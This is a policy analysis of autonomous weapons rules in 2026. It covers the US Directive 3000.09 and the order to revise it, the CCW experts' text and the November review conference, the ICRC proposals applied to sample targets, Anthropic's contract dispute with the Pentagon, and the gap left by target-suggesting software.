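The central rule of the US directive on autonomy in weapons is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require controlling it manually.

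On that reading, an officer who sends a radar-hunting drone to one valley for half an hour exercises judgment, even though the drone picks the radar. A fixed standard would be hard to write, because Trophy has to react in a fraction of a second while a search drone may circle for hours. But the flexible standard gives outsiders no way to tell when too little judgment is left, for example whether the level would still be appropriate if the officer extended the search to 500 square km and ten hours.

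The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons relies heavily on procedure. It requires a senior review on top of the usual testing and legal review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. The same officials must approve it again before forces receive it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify Congress of any waiver, report changes to the directive within 30 days, and list approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons every year through 2029.

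Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode. Operator-supervised systems don't need it either if they defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and if they fire only at objects. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles.

A supervised Phalanx gun defending its own ship is therefore exempt from the review. The Harpy would need the review, and so would a sentry gun that selected people as targets by itself, even with a guard watching it. Trophy would lose its exemption if its designers let it fire back automatically at the soldier who launched a rocket.

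The exemption for local defence fits the conditions in which automatic fire has worked best, but systems used for local defence do not always operate in those conditions. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003, for example, would probably have qualified for the exemption.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 rules.

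The order favours speed, although AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) notes that it also tells the department to adopt AI that respects the chain of command. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to its aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He feared that a rushed revision would weaken the requirements that weapons stay within a defined area, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. He also raised a risk seldom discussed in this debate, that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians in the hope that the host country would then restrict or expel American forces.

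The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further than the directive. It suggests that fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions, but does not supply them.

### The UN experts' text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts had the task of drafting elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group adopted a non-binding text, officially on 4 September 2026, though the last session ran past midnight and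 Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* dates the agreement to the 5th.

The adopted text's opening paragraph on the weapons themselves uses a capability test. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the group's understanding of this test on record a few hours before the adoption. He said the test is whether a system can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, regardless of its intended purpose or main function, and that the group had declined to adopt definitions based on either.

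Many weapons meet this test. A ship's gun built purely for defence meets it, as does a drone that hunts radars, and an air-defence system with an automatic mode seems to meet it even while the crew keep it in manual. Meeting the test makes these weapons subject to the text's requirements but does not make them illegal. The US directive, by contrast, exempts some of them from its senior review because of their role.

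In den Bosch also explained an exception that delegations had asked about. A system falls outside the text when people have determined the "specific group of targets" it will attack. He said this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A category within which the machine chooses does not count. Brimstone missiles fired at a tank column that the crew has seen would fall outside the text, but missiles sent to find any tanks in a valley would fall inside it. This is clearer than the US directive's "specific target groups", though it does not settle how to treat a formation that scatters.

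The chair summarised the text's requirements a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under the text, people must exercise control and judgment so that a weapon's use complies with the law that applies in armed conflict. They must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The text also contains measures to reduce risk over the weapon's whole life and provisions on responsibility.

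Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version restricts systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. The July draft had included a ban on using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as that law requires. Such a rule distinguishes between uses of a weapon more than between types of weapon. It might permit using a drone to search a mapped piece of desert for 20 minutes but ban using the same drone for ten hours over a road full of refugees.

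Late changes weakened the text. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on them. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Its scope was narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law, which leaves out the human rights rules that would govern police use. Austria's delegation gave a similar account, complaining that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

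The day before the adoption, the chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. He explained why in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked making existing duties look optional, so leaving the paragraph out was the only option nobody would veto.

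The loss of the reliability requirement is probably the most serious. A commander who knows that a weapon mistakes one lorry in 20 for a launcher can satisfy a requirement to understand its effects. Under a reliability requirement, that error rate would also have to be low enough. The July draft required only "adequately" reliable functions and set no figure, but it would have obliged testers to argue about the threshold.

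### The Red Cross proposals, tried on four targets

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the July draft but proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

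The restriction to military objectives by nature had already appeared in the drafts of May and December 2025 and then disappeared. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a warning that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does.

The committee gives three reasons for the ban on targeting people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals might also acquire them. The committee restricts attacks on objects to military objectives by nature because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. It contrasts them with a civilian bus that has carried soldiers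 and then gone back to its normal route.

An autonomous weapon could clearly attack an air-defence radar, because the ICRC lists military radars among objectives by nature and a profile made of radar signals does not represent people, even if a crew sits beside the antenna. Neither proposal protects people near the radar, so commanders would still need limits on area and time. A civilian air-traffic radar used by an army is a military objective only because of that use, so the weapon would not be allowed to attack it.

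A road bridge is also an objective only through its use, purpose or location, for instance because an armoured column has to cross it. The restriction would put it off limits to autonomous weapons, but armed forces would lose little by this. Bridges don't move, so planners can choose the bridge in advance and send a missile to it. Because a person has selected the target, the missile is not acting as an autonomous weapon.

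A lorry carrying troops is harder to classify. If the army has borrowed it from a dairy, then like the bus, it would be off limits to an autonomous weapon. A purpose-built troop carrier is more plausibly military by nature, but many army lorries have the same shape as commercial models and can't be distinguished from them on camera. If the weapon found the lorry by the body heat of the soldiers in the back, the weapon's target profile would represent people, and the ban would apply whoever owned the vehicle. Because lorries move, the restriction will let some escape when jamming stops a person from approving the attack.

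Because a crewed warship is military by nature, both proposals permit an autonomous attack that might drown 200 sailors, yet they ban one on a single soldier. That seems inconsistent if the objection is that machines should not choose whom to kill, but the ICRC's argument in this paper is mainly about the risk of hitting someone the law protects. The distinction is defensible on that ground, since a soldier can gain protection in seconds by surrendering, whereas a warship seldom stops being a lawful target. It is still imperfect, because a ship can also surrender, and a missile that recognises only its silhouette would sink it anyway.

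The restriction would also have covered the Russian drone that apparently aimed at propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia. Tanks at a petrol station could be military objectives only through their use, so the restriction would have prohibited making them a target class for an autonomous weapon. Under the text the experts adopted, the question would be whether the people who launched the drone could anticipate and limit its effects, which would be much harder for outsiders to judge.

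| Case | US directive (2023 version) | UN experts' text, on the chair's reading | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles to protect its own ship | Allowed without senior review | Covered, so the requirements on control and effects apply | Still allowed |
| Drone that searches an area for military radars | Allowed after senior review | Covered | Still allowed |
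| Missiles sent at a tank formation that the crew has identified | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sentry gun that selects people by itself | Allowed after senior review | Covered, with no specific ban | Banned |
| Drone that searches for civilian lorries used by troops | Allowed after senior review | Covered | Banned |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

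### Who wants a treaty, and what the November conference decided

The United States prefers national guidelines to an international treaty. According to Reuters, it also sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgment. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* notes that American diplomats helped to draft eleven guiding principles in 2019, under which people cannot delegate to machines their responsibility for obeying the law. This still allows a machine to choose the target, as long as somebody answers for the result.

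Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. Its delegate thought these weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. That would allow Russia to describe sending a drone towards the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as human control.

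Türkiye joined the consensus in September but attached a long list of understandings. It insisted that the text creates no new obligations and should not lead to a binding instrument. It read "must" in the draft as referring only to states' existing duties, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. It also said that control need not mean constant direct control, and that weapons may perform autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". That phrase could cover both a gun defending a frigate for ten minutes and a drone searching a province for anything that looks like a lorry.

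A majority of the convention's members are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 in August, and Human Rights Watch put the figure at 70 by early September, plus six states outside the convention. Many of these states favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve any question the experts had left open.

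The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and any one of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

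The members agreed instead to spend two years working on an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

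The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a mandate to produce an instrument for the first time, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028. The majority could instead pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as happened with the ban on anti-personnel mines. The UN General Assembly can act by vote, and in October 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees that calls for negotiations. A treaty made outside the CCW could be much stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and those furthest along with these weapons would probably stay out. A CCW protocol would have the same problem to a lesser degree, since it would bind only the members that accept it.

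### Anthropic's contract terms

Suppliers can also try to draw a line. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to AP, the company wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. In a statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. He distinguished them from fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without any human involvement. He thought that even these might one day be necessary for defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough and proper safeguards did not yet exist.

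Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. In a statement quoted by NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. In its claim about the operator, the department misreads the directive, which allows weapons that nobody supervises once they are active. But the claim may accurately describe how the department used Claude.

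If the department had no plans for such weapons, the dispute was about who sets the limit. The department has a good argument that a private company should not decide which lawful operations a military may carry out, especially if the company could withdraw its product during one. Anthropic's best argument is that legality is a poor test of whether a model works. A weapon can be lawful to own but too unreliable for a particular job, and the model's maker may know more about its failures than the buyer. The department also wrote the directive and can rewrite it, as the June order shows.

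Anthropic's rule against fully autonomous weapons would not have restricted Claude's work inside Maven during the campaign against Iran, because officers approved the strikes. A rule that excludes only fully autonomous weapons allows software to summarise, sort or suggest targets, however little time officers have to check them.

Anthropic sued over President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude and over Hegseth's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. The June memorandum then made the department's position in the dispute general policy. According to Mondaq, it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system they rely on. A supplier that insists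 on a limit now risks losing the business to one that doesn't, so contract terms offer weak protection unless the main suppliers all insist on the same limit.

### Decision support, which the weapons rules leave out

Software that only proposes targets falls outside all these limits because it does not engage them. The people who use it are still bound by the ordinary law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets, but none of the rules on autonomy specifies how long an officer must examine a proposed target or what evidence to require.

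The capability test partly closes the loophole that worried Sari, in which an official approves every attack without checking it. A drone that can fire by itself is still covered, whatever the official does. But the test does not cover a system that splits selecting and engaging targets between components. Suppose the same recognition software runs on a server and sends its choice to a bomber crew, and an officer has 20 seconds to approve. No component can do both tasks, so the experts' text does not apply, although the officer may contribute no more to the decision than the official who approves the drone's attacks.

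SIPRI (2025) wrote that states would have to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing arrangements for autonomous weapons. It also thought states might be missing an opportunity to align the talks on these weapons with the broader discussion of military AI. States have the same three choices for decision support.

Extending the UN process to target-nominating software could build on the language about human judgment that the experts have already agreed on. But it would also bring intelligence methods, which armies guard closely, into talks that barely reached consensus on weapons, and this would give the governments that resisted binding rules in November another reason to resist them.

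A new framework for all military AI could cover a program like Maven from image analysis to target lists, so no one would have to decide which parts count as support and which as a weapon. It would most likely be a set of political commitments, which states can agree on faster than a treaty but can also ignore more easily.

Adapting national rules looks more promising in the short run, because a defence ministry can do it without anyone else's consent. The Pentagon could require senior review of software that nominates targets, as it does for autonomous weapons. In his letter, Gallego encourages such changes by asking how the revised directive will prevent friendly fire caused by decision support systems' recommendations, and which staff will deal with the civilian harm these systems contribute to. Commanders may now skip target vetting. Even a small change could matter, such as making vetting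 compulsory for targets that software has proposed.
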